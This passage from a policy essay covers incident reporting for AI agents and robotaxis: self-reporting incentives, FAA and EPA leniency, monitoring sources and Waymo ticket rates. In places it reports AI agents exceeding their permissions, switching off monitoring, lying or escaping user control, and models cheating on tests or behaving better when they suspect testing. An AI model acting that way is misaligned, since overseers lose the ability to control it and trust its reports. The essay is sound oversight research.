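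Suppose an authority oversees 1,000 companies, 100 of which commit this violation, and it inspects one company in ten at random. Without self-reporting, it makes 100 inspections, finds about 10 violations and collects $500,000. If it sets r, the fine for those who confess, at $5,000, all 100 violators confess and it still collects $500,000. It then inspects one in ten of the other 900 companies, which takes 90 inspections instead of 100. Kaplow and Shavell favor self-reporting because of savings like these and because it benefits people who would rather pay a known sum than risk a large one. For anyone looking for precursors, a bigger advantage is that the authority now knows about 100 violations instead of 10.

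The model also helps with violations that are hard to detect. In the earlier example, a violation that did $50 of harm called for a $50,000 fine, more than most judges would impose. Under the model, a developer that reported the violation would pay $50. Only developers that concealed it would face the $50,000 fine, which judges might be more willing to impose as a punishment for concealment.

Full immunity, where r is zero, weakens deterrence somewhat. A company that stands to gain $3,000 from a violation will obey the rule when the expected penalty is $5,000. If confessing brings no penalty, it will break the rule, report itself and keep the $3,000. The FAA refuses the waiver for deliberate acts because somebody who plans a violation can also plan the report.

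Immunity can weaken deterrence even for accidental violations, where nobody weighed the gain beforehand. The threat of a penalty is one reason to spend money on training, testing and double-checking. Pilots have a stronger reason than penalties to be careful, since they are on board. The engineers who write a robotaxi's software are usually not in the car when it makes a mistake, so an AI authority has less room than the FAA to waive penalties completely.

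Kaplow and Shavell identify situations in which self-reporting brings little benefit. If police stand at the roadside and watch for illegal turns, drivers' confessions don't reduce the number of officers needed. When a violation is trivial, processing a confession can also cost more than it saves. In the earlier San Francisco parking illustration, the fine for confessing, r, could be at most $5.75, and handling the payment might cost more than that. A robotaxi operator could avoid this problem by reporting its violations in one file a month. Finally, some violators don't confess because they underestimate the risk of getting caught or don't know they have broken a rule.

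### Leniency alongside enforcement

Since 2015, under its Compliance Program, the FAA has also been more lenient about violations that its own inspectors find. *Aviation Safety* (2020), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explains that an inspector can respond to an honest mistake with counselling, training or a change in procedures if the person or company is willing and able to comply. Inspectors must still refer a case for legal action if the violation was intentional or reckless or created an unacceptable risk, or if the violator failed to complete a correction.

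Warning letters and similar administrative actions fell from more than 6,000 in 2012 to fewer than 2,000 in 2019. Fines, suspensions and other legal actions fell only slightly, so counselling seems to have mostly replaced the mild penalties. Officials in six of the seven FAA field offices that GAO interviewed said it had become easier to get cooperation from the companies they oversee.

None of this shows that flying became safer, and in 2020 GAO criticized the FAA for not having checked whether it had. GAO later confirmed that by May 2025 the FAA had completed four years of annual internal assessments. These cover, among other goals, whether violators correct the problems that inspectors find. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show whether the same problems recur after an airline corrects them.

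In a July 2025 audit, the Transportation Department's inspector general found signs of such repetition at SkyWest, a regional airline where the FAA had left problems with maintenance practices unresolved for more than four years. FAA inspectors did not always notice when a violation recurred, and their managers may not have used the most effective remedies when it did. Behm (2026) told Congress in *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities* that inspectors who don't consistently review past data miss the chance to deal with root causes. He also reported that inspectors had trouble getting records from airlines' safety management systems, although one aim of the lenient policy is an open exchange of data.

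These audits show that counselling can become routine, but they don't prove that leniency caused the problems. The FAA was short of staff, with a third of the inspector posts vacant at the office that oversees United Airlines, and an office that imposed fines could have missed the same patterns.

Environmental regulators have tested leniency towards companies for longer. Under its 1995 Audit Policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency can reduce the fine for a company that finds its own violation, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it. The agency waives the whole part of the fine that reflects the seriousness of the offence if the company found the violation through a systematic audit, and three quarters of that part otherwise. It can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. This fits Kaplow and Shavell's model well, because a company that has to hand back its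 gain has no reason to commit the violation and then confess.

Researchers disagree about how much the policy achieves. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, 2004) compared the violations that companies disclosed with those the agency found itself. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and more often concerned paperwork than pollution. But *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, 2011) found that facilities that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Those that volunteered may have been about to improve anyway, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized trial would provide.

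In an earlier paper, *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently been through some form of enforcement. The formula predicts this, since a company that has just been inspected probably has a higher estimate of p. An authority that replaces inspections with leniency may therefore receive fewer disclosures.

Minor disclosures are more useful for early warning than Pfaff and Sanchirico's title suggests, because early warning depends on minor events. The danger is that companies will disclose paperwork errors and keep quiet about the minor events that precede serious ones.

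### Proposals for AI near misses

Several researchers want to bring aviation's approach to AI. In 2023, Shrishak, of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, proposed giving the people and companies who develop, design and deploy AI incentives to share near misses through a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive system. He objected that existing catalogues of AI incidents rely on press reports, which usually appear only after someone has been harmed.

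The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University proposes a hybrid reporting system with three channels. The law would require organizations to report certain incidents, a voluntary channel would take events the law doesn't cover, and a third channel would be open to the public, journalists and watchdog groups. All three would collect a standard set of information, and an independent agency would investigate the most significant incidents. CSET doesn't rely on voluntary reporting alone because, in health care, it missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare.

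Wei and Heim are more doubtful about the aviation model. Their nine case studies cover nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. They call ASRS the gold standard of voluntary reporting, but point out that American railways have had a close copy of it, also run by NASA, and only 23 of about 800 companies took part. Some of those withdrew because they thought it ineffective, so an independent and trusted recipient was evidently not enough to secure wide participation.

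AI developers may be no keener than the railways to take part. They compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share information about their models. Labour unions help to run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions. Wei and Heim also worry that a regulator that depends on companies' goodwill could end up serving those companies' interests.

The three positions conflict less than they seem to. CSET's voluntary channel could work much as Shrishak suggests, and Wei and Heim also favour a mixture of systems for different reporters. The remaining dispute is over how much a voluntary system could collect from AI companies. Kaplow and Shavell's formula suggests it would collect little. Most minor violations by chatbots and agents carry no fine for the developer, so a promise to waive fines gives it no reason to report them. If F is zero, p × F is also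 zero, and a developer that loses anything by reporting will keep quiet.

An authority could change this by punishing concealment but not the failure itself. A developer would then face no penalty for an agent that opened the wrong file, but could face a large one for knowing about a pattern of such cases and hiding it. Alternatively, the authority or the developers could pay for reports, as software companies already pay outsiders who find security holes. Robotaxi operators are easier to motivate because they already hold permits that they could lose.

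A voluntary reporting system also has to fit around the thresholds above which AI laws make reporting mandatory. The FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024), which lets companies disclose their own apparent violations, excludes those already required to report failures and defects. The same limit would make sense for AI, because a developer should not earn leniency for a report it already has to make, such as telling an authority that someone has died.

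The United States has no obvious equivalent of NASA for AI. Bills in Congress have proposed creating or exploring a voluntary reporting system at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that writes technical standards and does not regulate AI companies. This would keep reports away from anyone with the power to issue fines. But the institute could not order a fix either, so it would need to send its alerts to somebody who could.

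### Who reports when software makes the mistake

ASRS relies on a person who made a mistake, knows about it and fears the consequences. When a driverless car or an AI agent makes the mistake, nobody fits that description exactly, but four groups each know part of what happened.

| Possible reporter | What they may know | Why they may keep quiet | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer or fleet operator | Logs, software versions, similar cases elsewhere | Lawsuits, recalls, competitors | Lower penalties for prompt reports |
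| Its employees | Test results, warnings that managers ignored | Fear of dismissal, confidentiality agreements | A confidential outside channel, a ban on retaliation |
| A business that uses the system | What an agent did with its files and accounts | Embarrassment, contracts, its own legal duties | Anonymity, contracts that allow reporting |
| An individual user | The wrong answer and what came of it | Not noticing, or not knowing whom to tell | A simple form inside the product |

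Companies are the most valuable reporters, because only they can see that the same thing happened to forty customers. But the FAA's conditions would have to change before they could apply to a company. A fleet that collects thousands of tickets a year could never meet a requirement of five years without a violation. Keeping a separate record for each type of fault would make more sense, so that an operator with a long list of parking offences could still get credit for reporting the first time one of its cars misread a police officer's hand signal.

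The word "inadvertent" needs adapting too. The first time a robotaxi passes a stopped school bus, the operator presumably did not intend it. If the operator learns of the fault and keeps the same software on the road, later violations are partly its choice. Protection could therefore end a fixed period after the operator discovers the fault. This would resemble the FAA's rule that failing to complete a correction leads to legal action.

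Employees often know about a failure before their managers acknowledge it. If an employee's report earned the company no leniency, managers would have a reason to discourage reporting, but full leniency would reward the company for a disclosure it might have tried to prevent. One compromise would be to protect the employee in every case, but the company only if it made its own report within a few days of learning about the problem.

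Business customers and users can fill gaps in what developers know. For example, an agent's developer may have no access to the payroll system where the agent opened the wrong file. But users rarely go to the government. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which 81% of consumers with a product problem had told the shop or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and only 10% a public authority. An official website for chatbot complaints would probably miss most of them unless the companies that run the chatbots had to pass on the complaints they received.

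Several reporting channels can work together if someone combines the reports. Wei and Heim describe a study that estimated the FAA's database included 91% of aircraft collisions with birds and other wildlife. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that someone else had also filed.

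The closest match to a pilot is a lawyer who discovers an invented citation after filing it. The lawyer made the mistake, knows about it before the judge does, and fears a penalty. Courts could promise a reduced sanction to any lawyer who corrected the filing within 10 days and named the AI tool, its version and the question that produced the citation. These reports would help fill the gap in the public database about which tools invent citations. Lawyers who ignored a warning that the citation was false would not qualify, for the same reason that pilots who break rules on purpose do not.

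### Trade secrets and lawsuits

A useful report on an AI failure may contain the details a developer least wants to reveal, such as the model's instructions, the tools it could use and how it got past a safeguard. Competitors could learn from the report without having made the mistake themselves. Some reports, such as an exact description of how an agent switched off its monitoring, would help attackers as well as other developers.

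NASA can conceal one pilot among thousands by deleting names, but so few companies run robotaxis in San Francisco that a date and a street would probably identify the operator. The organization that receives the reports could keep the full logs private and publish only the type of failure, the conditions that produced it and the remedy. It could also wait until it had similar reports from several companies. Waiting would protect the reporters but delay the warning, and the crew of TWA 514 needed a warning within six weeks.

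Fear of lawsuits can outweigh any leniency a regulator offers. Take the company in the earlier example, which expects to pay $5,000 on average if it keeps quiet. If a report would add $20,000 to its expected legal costs, the company will keep quiet even when the regulator charges it nothing. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports for use in court. They also note that companies may deliberately keep fewer records when they expect those records to turn up in a lawsuit, which would leave engineers with less to learn from.

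Lawmakers could protect the report without protecting the facts in it. Someone hurt by a robotaxi could still demand the car's logs and question the company's engineers, but could not use its voluntary report as an admission of fault. The FAA similarly ignores what a pilot told NASA but acts on what a controller saw. Broader protection would be risky because manufacturers have used confidential settlements and court orders to keep the public from learning about defective products.

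### Employees who report their employers

Whistleblower laws protect people who report someone else's wrongdoing, usually an employer's, while ASRS mainly protects people who report their own mistakes. People who report AI failures need both protections, because those who see a model fail often work for the company that would prefer not to discuss it.

California's SB 53 bans developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report dangers, and requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. The ban may not protect people who report minor violations, because it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they reasonably believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk.

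California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law, but an AI agent can exceed its assigned task without breaking any law. An engineer who reported that an agent kept opening payroll files would therefore probably have little legal protection, even though the report could be a valuable early warning.

Anonymity helps, but Wei and Heim found evidence that people still fear discovery when they use anonymous systems. In a team of six engineers, a manager may need only one technical detail to guess who wrote a report. An outside organization could reduce this risk by rewriting the report, as NASA does, before anyone at the company sees it.

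### The objection about wealthy companies

ASRS's waiver mostly benefits individuals, and many people would find it hard to accept offering the same waiver to a large AI company. A pilot who loses a licence for three months may lose three months' pay. A company with billions of dollars in revenue can afford the fine, and leniency could allow it to test unfinished software on the public and report the violations afterwards. Human drivers who run a red light also can't avoid the ticket by reporting themselves.

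Leniency doesn't have to mean immunity. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a violator who reports still pays a sanction, r, and the Environmental Protection Agency can still take back what the violator gained. An authority could also require the company to compensate anyone it harmed, meet a deadline for the repair and lose its protection if the fault came back. A company that accepted all of those terms would still be held largely accountable. The authority would have to enforce them, though, and the SkyWest audit shows that even a well-funded regulator with written procedures can leave a problem open for four years.

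The objection is strongest when the authority already has the evidence. Kaplow and Shavell argue that the discount for confessing should be large when the police know little and small when they have almost solved the case. By that reasoning, a robotaxi operator should pay the ordinary ticket if its car parks illegally in front of an officer. It should get a discount for reporting that a car nearly failed to detect a cyclist on an empty road at night, since no officer saw the incident and the cyclist may not have noticed it.

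## Finding failures that nobody reports

If a car's operator doesn't report a near miss with a cyclist, the only trace may be in the car's own records. Other failures leave traces outside the company, such as a customer's complaint, an emergency call or a news story, and testers can provoke some failures deliberately. Each source misses different failures, so an authority that checks several can find more of the failures that operators don't report.

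| Source | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company logs and automated monitors | Anything a machine can measure, in every copy of the system | Wrong answers that look normal, effects on bystanders | Storage, false alarms, loss of privacy |
| User complaints | Bad answers and unwanted actions | Errors the user doesn't notice | Staff time to sort vague reports |
| Emergency calls and cameras | Effects on other people | Events with no witness or camera nearby | Dispatchers' time, false alarms |
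| Public incident databases | Failures that reached the press or social media | Most minor failures, most technical causes | Editors' time, or sorting errors by software |
| Independent tests | Failures per attempt, under the same conditions for each model | Situations the testers did not think of | Building realistic scenarios |

### Automated monitors and people

Even a company with full access to its own systems relies on people to find many failures. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers and customers reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, and automated monitors found the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported 13.7%.

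The AI services were new, which explains part of the difference. Nearly half were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of software. A language model can also return a fluent wrong answer without any error message. A user may notice the mistake, but a monitor that looks for crashes and delays will miss it.

The 38.3% figure covers more than AI misbehaviour, so it doesn't measure the share of misbehaviour that monitors miss. Among the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues examined closely, only 14.5% involved bad output, such as poor answers or a faulty content filter. The others were failed deployments and slow or unavailable services. People probably found a higher share of the bad answers. The 38.3% figure also leaves out every failure that neither a person nor a monitor noticed, and monitors may have improved since early 2024.

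People raised fewer false alarms than monitors (6.6% compared with 11.0%), but their reports took longer to resolve. A monitor's alert usually identifies the failed service, whereas a customer may know only that the answers have got worse. Engineers had to pass 14.3% of the human reports to another team, compared with 9.3% of the automated ones.

A regulator that asked a developer only how many violations its monitors had caught would miss many bad answers, so it should also ask what complaints the developer had received. Not every developer makes it easy to complain. Sidhu and colleagues read the public safety policies of 11 AI developers and found a clear reporting channel in six. Eight offered rewards for finding security holes. The companies may do more in practice than their policies describe.

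### Emergency calls in San Francisco

In late May 2022, San Francisco's emergency managers began to notice 911 calls about driverless cars blocking traffic. California's regulators did not collect data on these stops, so the main public record began with those calls. By September the city had listed 48 incidents, 28 from 911 calls and 20 from social media, according to a letter to NHTSA from the City and County of San Francisco (2023).

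By the end of the year the list had grown to 92 incidents, enough to show some patterns, which the city's transport agency, SFMTA, described in its *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter (0002)* (2023). In 15% of the incidents, several Cruise cars had stopped together, which suggests a common cause more strongly than the same number of separate stops would. Four junctions appeared more than once. 70% of the incidents were on the 12% of streets where most severe and fatal crashes happen, although busy streets also have more people to call in a report.

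The reports also included near misses that no crash-reporting rule covered. In January 2023 a Waymo car drove into a construction site and stopped just short of an open trench where city employees were working. SFMTA's *San Francisco Comments on the Draft Resolution Approving Authorization for Waymo* (2023) includes this case and shows reported incidents for both companies rising from 24 in January to 87 in April.

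By August 2023 the total was almost 600, which the City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) calls "likely a fraction of actual incidents". Many of the stops happened late at night, when few people were around, and SFMTA's *Protest of Waymo LLC Tier 3 Advice Letter (0001)* (2023) adds that many witnesses would not think to call 911. The city couldn't say how large the fraction was because the operators did not disclose how often their cars stopped.

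The power cut of December 20, 2025 made a rough answer possible. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 separate incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, most of them from calls to 311, the city's non-emergency line. Waymo's data showed 829 cars in the affected area and the 1,593 stops of more than two minutes mentioned earlier, or about 38 stops for every reported incident.

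The true gap was probably smaller, since a quarter of the reports mentioned more than one car and many of the stops may have bothered nobody. But the public reports also missed serious cases. Somebody had to retrieve a car by hand at least 63 times, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, an account by the county's transportation authority (SFCTA). Even if every one of the 42 reports had concerned a different retrieval, a third of the retrievals would be missing.

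City employees were also too busy that night to write everything down. The records include seven incidents in which Waymo cars blocked public transport, but SFMTA says that its controllers reported others only verbally. An authority that relies on records like these may miss the largest share of failures on the worst days.

The city's records showed how the stops affected other people, which Waymo's total did not. One ambulance arrived 40 minutes late because of a stalled car, and one public transport vehicle waited 41 minutes. Waymo had given the state's public utilities commission details of the stops but claimed confidentiality, so the city could not compare them with its dispatch records to find out which of the 1,593 stops mattered most.

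Emergency records also contain false alarms. In December 2022, Cruise or its partner OnStar called 911 three times about unresponsive passengers who turned out to be asleep. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) reported the same problem in Los Angeles. A simple count of emergency calls about robotaxis would include these cases, although they don't indicate any fault in the driving.

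Cameras avoid some of these weaknesses, because a camera on a school bus records an illegal pass whether or not anyone reports it. Nobody has an equivalent for chatbots, whose failures mostly happen in private. But people who run the websites, accounts and software projects that AI agents use sometimes see the agents' failures.

### What developers disclose about their agents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, the model-sharing company Hugging Face, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported incidents in which an AI model went beyond its limits and acted against real systems without authorization. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, placed these incidents as a group at Level 2 on its five-level scale. On that scale, which IST defines in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Level 0 means nobody has observed any warning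 signs, Level 1 means they have appeared only in research or controlled tests, and Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use or several research findings that point to the same behaviour.

These lower levels depend on where a behaviour appeared and how often, not on how much damage it could have done. An agent using one unauthorized password and an agent attacking a stranger's software could both count as isolated incidents. Aviation's method would distinguish between them because it rates the worst likely outcome and the barriers that remained.

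Developers' public policies reveal little about minor misbehaviour. The policies that Sidhu and colleagues read mostly describe how a company would look for failures, for example by filtering what its models produce or investigating alerts. About half describe a dedicated system for responding to incidents, and OpenAI's mentions such a plan without giving operational details. Four of the 11 clearly give employees a way to raise concerns, but those concerns need not reach anyone outside the company. An outsider could not tell from these policies how many times a company's agents had opened files outside their tasks, or how serious the company thought each case was.

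Even a published count would depend on how much activity the company checks. If a company checked a tenth of its agents' sessions one year and all of them the next, it could find about ten times as many violations even if the agents behaved the same way in both years.

### Public incident databases

Without regular incident counts from developers, outsiders depend largely on public collections drawn from the press and social media. In *AI incident reporting*, Shaffer Shane counted more than 10,000 AI safety incidents in news reports since 2014, and urged the British government to learn of new harms through formal reports instead of the news.

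The AI Incident Database is the most carefully edited of these collections. Anyone can submit a case, and editors check it and group articles about the same event. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that the database held 962 incidents, based on 4,743 reports, in March 2025. Atherton's (2025) roundup for August to October 2025 covered incident numbers 1153 to 1253, or about 34 a month. At that pace the numbers would have reached about 1,700 by the end of November 2026. Some of the incidents came to light long after they happened, so the number added in a month doesn't show how many happened that month.

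The database is much weaker on causes, because news stories rarely contain enough technical detail for an engineer to avoid the same mistake. Its editors began to record companies' responses in 2023, but Richards and colleagues found one for only 5.8% of new incidents. They describe an exception from outside the database, a study that identified 24 sources of risk behind the first pedestrian death in a self-driving car crash. The study was possible because public investigators had published detailed reports. Minor failures hardly ever receive that kind of investigation.

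The OECD's monitor is far larger, with about 14,783 incidents and hazards in May 2026. It takes news from Event Registry and uses AI to write its summaries. The total is a poor count of failures, since one entry can cover many events. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is a single entry about more than 300 incidents. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026) covers injuries to test drivers, blocked emergency services and a fatal collision. The monitor also lists Ukraine's use of AI-controlled turrets against enemy drones as an incident, although the turrets worked as their operators intended.

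MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes incidents from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to sort them by cause and type of harm. This is useful because, as Sidhu and colleagues note, nobody has applied any one of the database's own classification schemes to all of its entries. But the tracker does not look for incidents itself, so it misses any that the database misses.

The Loss of Control Observatory comes closest to a record of low-severity violations by agents. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs it with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. The observatory searches X for conversations and command-line sessions in which an AI system lied, ignored instructions or escaped its user's control. Eastern Eye (2026) reported that it had recorded more than 1,600 incidents so far in 2026, including more than 300 in July, nearly double June's total.

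The increase could partly reflect growing interest in the subject. In an earlier sample from October 2025 to March 2026, the observatory's researchers found 698 incidents in about 183,000 shared transcripts. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing such behaviour rose only 1.7-fold, so interest alone seems unlikely to explain the growth. But people were also giving agents more work, and X has no record of how many tasks went well.

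Most of the 2026 cases came from software developers, who use agents at work and can often tell what an agent has done. A payroll clerk whose agent opened the wrong file might not notice, and even if they did, would have good reasons not to post about it. The observatory says its figures are probably too low. Shaffer Shane wanted companies and public bodies to report such failures, but the centre he works for, which runs the observatory, now has to find them on social media.

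These collections are better for discovering a new kind of failure than for measuring how common it is. One credible transcript of an agent deleting files against instructions justifies asking the developer how many similar cases are in its logs. But if the number of posts rises from 150 to 300, agents have not necessarily become twice as dangerous.

### Tests under known conditions

Testers know how many chances a model had to fail, which nobody can learn from social media. In the experiments by Shen described earlier, two versions of a model attempted the same 32 tasks, so neither could look worse just because it had harder tasks. Complaints do not allow such a comparison, because a model with many users could attract more complaints than a worse model with few users.

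A test result still does not predict how often a customer's agent will cheat. Suppose a model always cheats in one of 25 test scenarios and never in the other 24. If each scenario is run equally often, its cheating rate is 4%. The agent may cheat on half of a customer's tasks if half resemble that scenario, or never if none do. A different mix of tasks could also reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores.

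Test scenarios also tend to make cheating tempting, since a test in which no model ever cheated would reveal little. That could make cheating rates higher than in ordinary use. But a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual.

A developer could check how well its tests match real use by searching a random sample of its logs for the kind of cheating the tests measure. If a new version cheats half as often as the old one in the tests but just as often in the logs, the tests probably lack something that matters in real work.

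### Logs without conversations

Searching the logs is also the most intrusive way to find failures, because the logs can contain medical questions, business plans and other people's letters. Removing names may not protect privacy. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from anonymized data. They also point out a conflict between privacy and diagnosis, since the details that identify a user may be the ones an investigator needs to trace the cause of a failure.

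Robotaxi stops are a fairly easy case. SFMTA wants their number, duration and location made public, and argues that companies should not be able to keep events on a public road secret. California's new report on immobilized cars covers details such as the speed limit and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, and none of them requires a passenger's name. But if a car stopped outside somebody's home, the exact time and address could reveal who was travelling. A regulator could collect the exact minute, which it needs to compare stops with ambulance records, and publish only the hour and the neighbourhood.

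For an agent that breaks a limit, a regulator could usually start with these fields:

- the model, its version and the date
- the type of task and the limit that the agent broke
- the tools and permissions it had
- whether a safeguard or a person stopped it, and what harm followed
- how the company found out

None of them requires sharing the conversation. In the payroll example, the regulator needs to know that the agent opened staff records while it had a working email account, but not whose salary it saw. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that reporters mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown, and that each case have a number so the company can add the cause later.

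Sometimes a regulator doesn't need a record of each event. If software can reliably recognize the failure, such as an attempt to use a forbidden password, monthly counts of failures and tasks are enough to see whether the problem grew after an update. Counts are not enough when people disagree about what belongs in the category. One company might count every false statement by an agent as deception, and another only those that hid a broken rule. In such cases, someone has to read a sample of the conversations. An examiner could do this on the company's premises and take away only the findings.

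Reports of rare failures are the hardest to handle, because they can be the most informative and the easiest to trace to a person. If only one hospital in a region uses a particular AI agent, a report of a medication error in March identifies the hospital and perhaps the patient. The regulator may need those details even if the public sees only "medical error".

The company also has to keep the evidence long enough for a pattern to appear. If it deletes all its logs after 30 days, nobody can go back to January's cases when similar ones turn up in April. It could instead keep the basic fields for several years and delete conversations quickly unless they are linked to an unexplained failure.

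## Turning counts into rates and warnings

San Francisco gave Waymo's cars seven times as many parking tickets in 2025 as in 2024. The count alone cannot show whether the cars parked worse, made more trips or met stricter enforcement. To narrow down the explanations, an analyst who has collected reports goes through five steps:

1. Merge reports that describe the same event.
2. Group the events by likely cause and software version.
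3. Divide each group by its exposure, such as miles, trips or tasks.
4. Compare the resulting rate with a baseline, such as last year's rate.
5. Rank the unusual groups so that a person can investigate the most worrying ones first.

At best, this produces a signal, a pattern that is unlikely to be due to chance and deserves investigation but does not prove a defect.

### Merging and grouping reports

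A bus driver, two neighbours and the operator may all report the same robotaxi for blocking a junction. Matching the time, place and licence plate will find most of these duplicates, but the analyst also has to decide which version to keep. In the release notes for its crash data, Waymo (2025) describes a crash that had no reported injuries until the third version of the company's report. Anyone who had kept only the first version would have missed the injury. Waymo also corrected the dates of three crashes, which it had listed by when it received notice instead of when they happened. An error like that can prevent two reports of one event from matching, or assign the event to the wrong software version.

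Whether to count events that share a trigger separately or together depends on the purpose of the count. An analyst measuring the disruption from the December 2025 power cut should count all 1,593 long stops by Waymo's cars, but one looking for a new software fault should count them as one event.

Grouping by cause is difficult because nobody knows the cause yet. Gomez and colleagues suggest linking incidents that share a technical, capability or contextual cause, with a different time window for each type. In practice, an analyst has to start from facts already in the report. For a car, these might be the rule it broke, the road layout and the software version. For an agent, they might be the limit it broke, the tool it was using and the model version.

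Groups that are too narrow or too broad can hide a fault. Suppose an update makes an agent ignore limits on file access, and an analyst sorts these violations into six categories by file type. Each category normally has 2 violations a week and now has 4, which would happen by chance about one week in seven. Together, the six categories have 24 violations instead of 12, which would happen by chance only about one week in 700. But if the analyst merges file access violations with invented citations and rude answers, the extra 12 could go unnoticed among hundreds of unrelated violations.

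### Ticket clusters in San Francisco and Austin

Waymo received 8,309 tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and mid-July 2026. Of these, 577 were for stops at 85 North Point Street, near Fisherman's Wharf, and 369 were for stops at 150 Beach Street, together about 11% of the total. A stretch of Drumm Street accounted for another 288, according to Electrek. The most common violation, with 2,038 tickets, was parking in stands reserved for buses and other specific vehicles.

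Electrek thinks the clusters point to pickup and drop-off spots where the software keeps making the same choice. That is plausible, and it gives an engineer somewhere to start. But the tickets don't show how often the cars stopped at each address. North Point Street accounts for 7% of the tickets, so if it also accounted for 7% of Waymo's stops in the city, its ticket rate would be average. An officer who patrols Fisherman's Wharf every day would also produce a cluster there, and so would a block with many tourists and no legal place to stop.

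In Austin, 64 of Waymo's 83 parking citations were for tow-away zones. Popa calls this a "system-level bug" that every car running the software shares, but the city may enforce tow-away zones more strictly than other parking rules. Waymo could test for a bug by checking when and where the stops occurred. If the software misreads signs that apply only at rush hour, the violations should cluster at those hours and turn up in other cities with similar signs. If the map has an error, they should cluster on particular blocks and stop when Waymo corrects the map.

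Clusters can also arise by chance, particularly when someone looks for them after the fact. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, which summarizes Waymo's filings with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), lists the five areas with the most collisions in each quarter of 2025. Only one of the five from the third quarter was still on the list in the fourth. The top five had 26 of the quarter's 266 collisions, so each had about five, and an area can easily have five in one quarter and two in the next. For an address with 577 tickets, random variation would typically change the count by only a few dozen. In either case, a good precaution is to use one period to find a cluster and a later period to test it.

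### Did the ticket rate rise?

Operators report their trips to the CPUC, which makes it possible to calculate a rate. Platform Aeronaut, a website that compiles the filings, lists Waymo's trips by month. Abdelhalim's *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* uses the same filings and counts 13.8 million trips from August 2023 to December 2025, which is consistent with the monthly figures.

| Period | San Francisco parking tickets | Waymo trips in California | Tickets per 100,000 trips |
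|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 589 | 3.08 million | 19 |
| 2025 | 4,178 | 10.48 million | 40 |
| January to June 2026 | About 3,740 (estimated from 4,131 by July 19) | At least 8.13 million | At most 46 |

Tickets rose about sevenfold from 2024 to 2025, while trips rose about 3.4-fold. Growth in trips therefore explains roughly half of the increase, and the number of tickets per trip roughly doubled. Chance can't explain the rest, because a count of 589 would usually vary by less than 50 in either direction.

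The true increase was probably larger, since the tickets are from San Francisco but the trips are from all over California. Waymo expanded into Los Angeles in 2024. When it suspended service there during unrest in June 2025, its statewide trips fell by a third from the previous month. If Los Angeles accounted for a third of the trips in 2025 and almost none in 2024, tickets per trip in the San Francisco area tripled.

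Tickets per mile also rose in the most recent period. InsideEVs reported 18.2 million driverless miles in San Francisco through January 2025. Waymo's totals for the Bay Area were 53.5 million by the end of 2025 and 82.4 million by the end of June 2026. Dividing tickets by miles gives roughly 110 tickets per million miles for most of 2025 and 130 for the first half of 2026. Tickets per trip and tickets per car, the measure discussed earlier, rose by similar proportions.

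A higher ticket rate still doesn't prove that the software parks less carefully than before. Officers may have ticketed a larger share of illegal stops, or demand may have grown fastest on streets with no legal kerb space. The 2024 figure is from a Washington Post analysis and the later ones are from records that Gazetteer SF obtained, so the two sources may count tickets slightly differently. Longer waits between passengers would also have given the cars more time to collect tickets, but that explanation looks unlikely because Abdelhalim found that the average wait fell to about 18 minutes by the end of 2025.

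### Choosing exposure and a baseline

The right measure of exposure is the number of opportunities for the failure. For illegal parking, that is the number of stops, which Waymo knows but the public does not. Trips are a reasonable substitute. Miles are worse, because a long freeway trip adds many miles but no extra stops.

The choice matters even more for agents, because their tasks are getting longer. Suppose an agent breaks a limit once in 1,000 actions. If a typical task takes 10 actions, the agent breaks a limit in about 1% of tasks. If customers start giving it tasks of 50 actions, that rises to about 5%, even though the rate per action hasn't changed. Customers would want to know about the increase, so a developer should report violations per task as well as per action.

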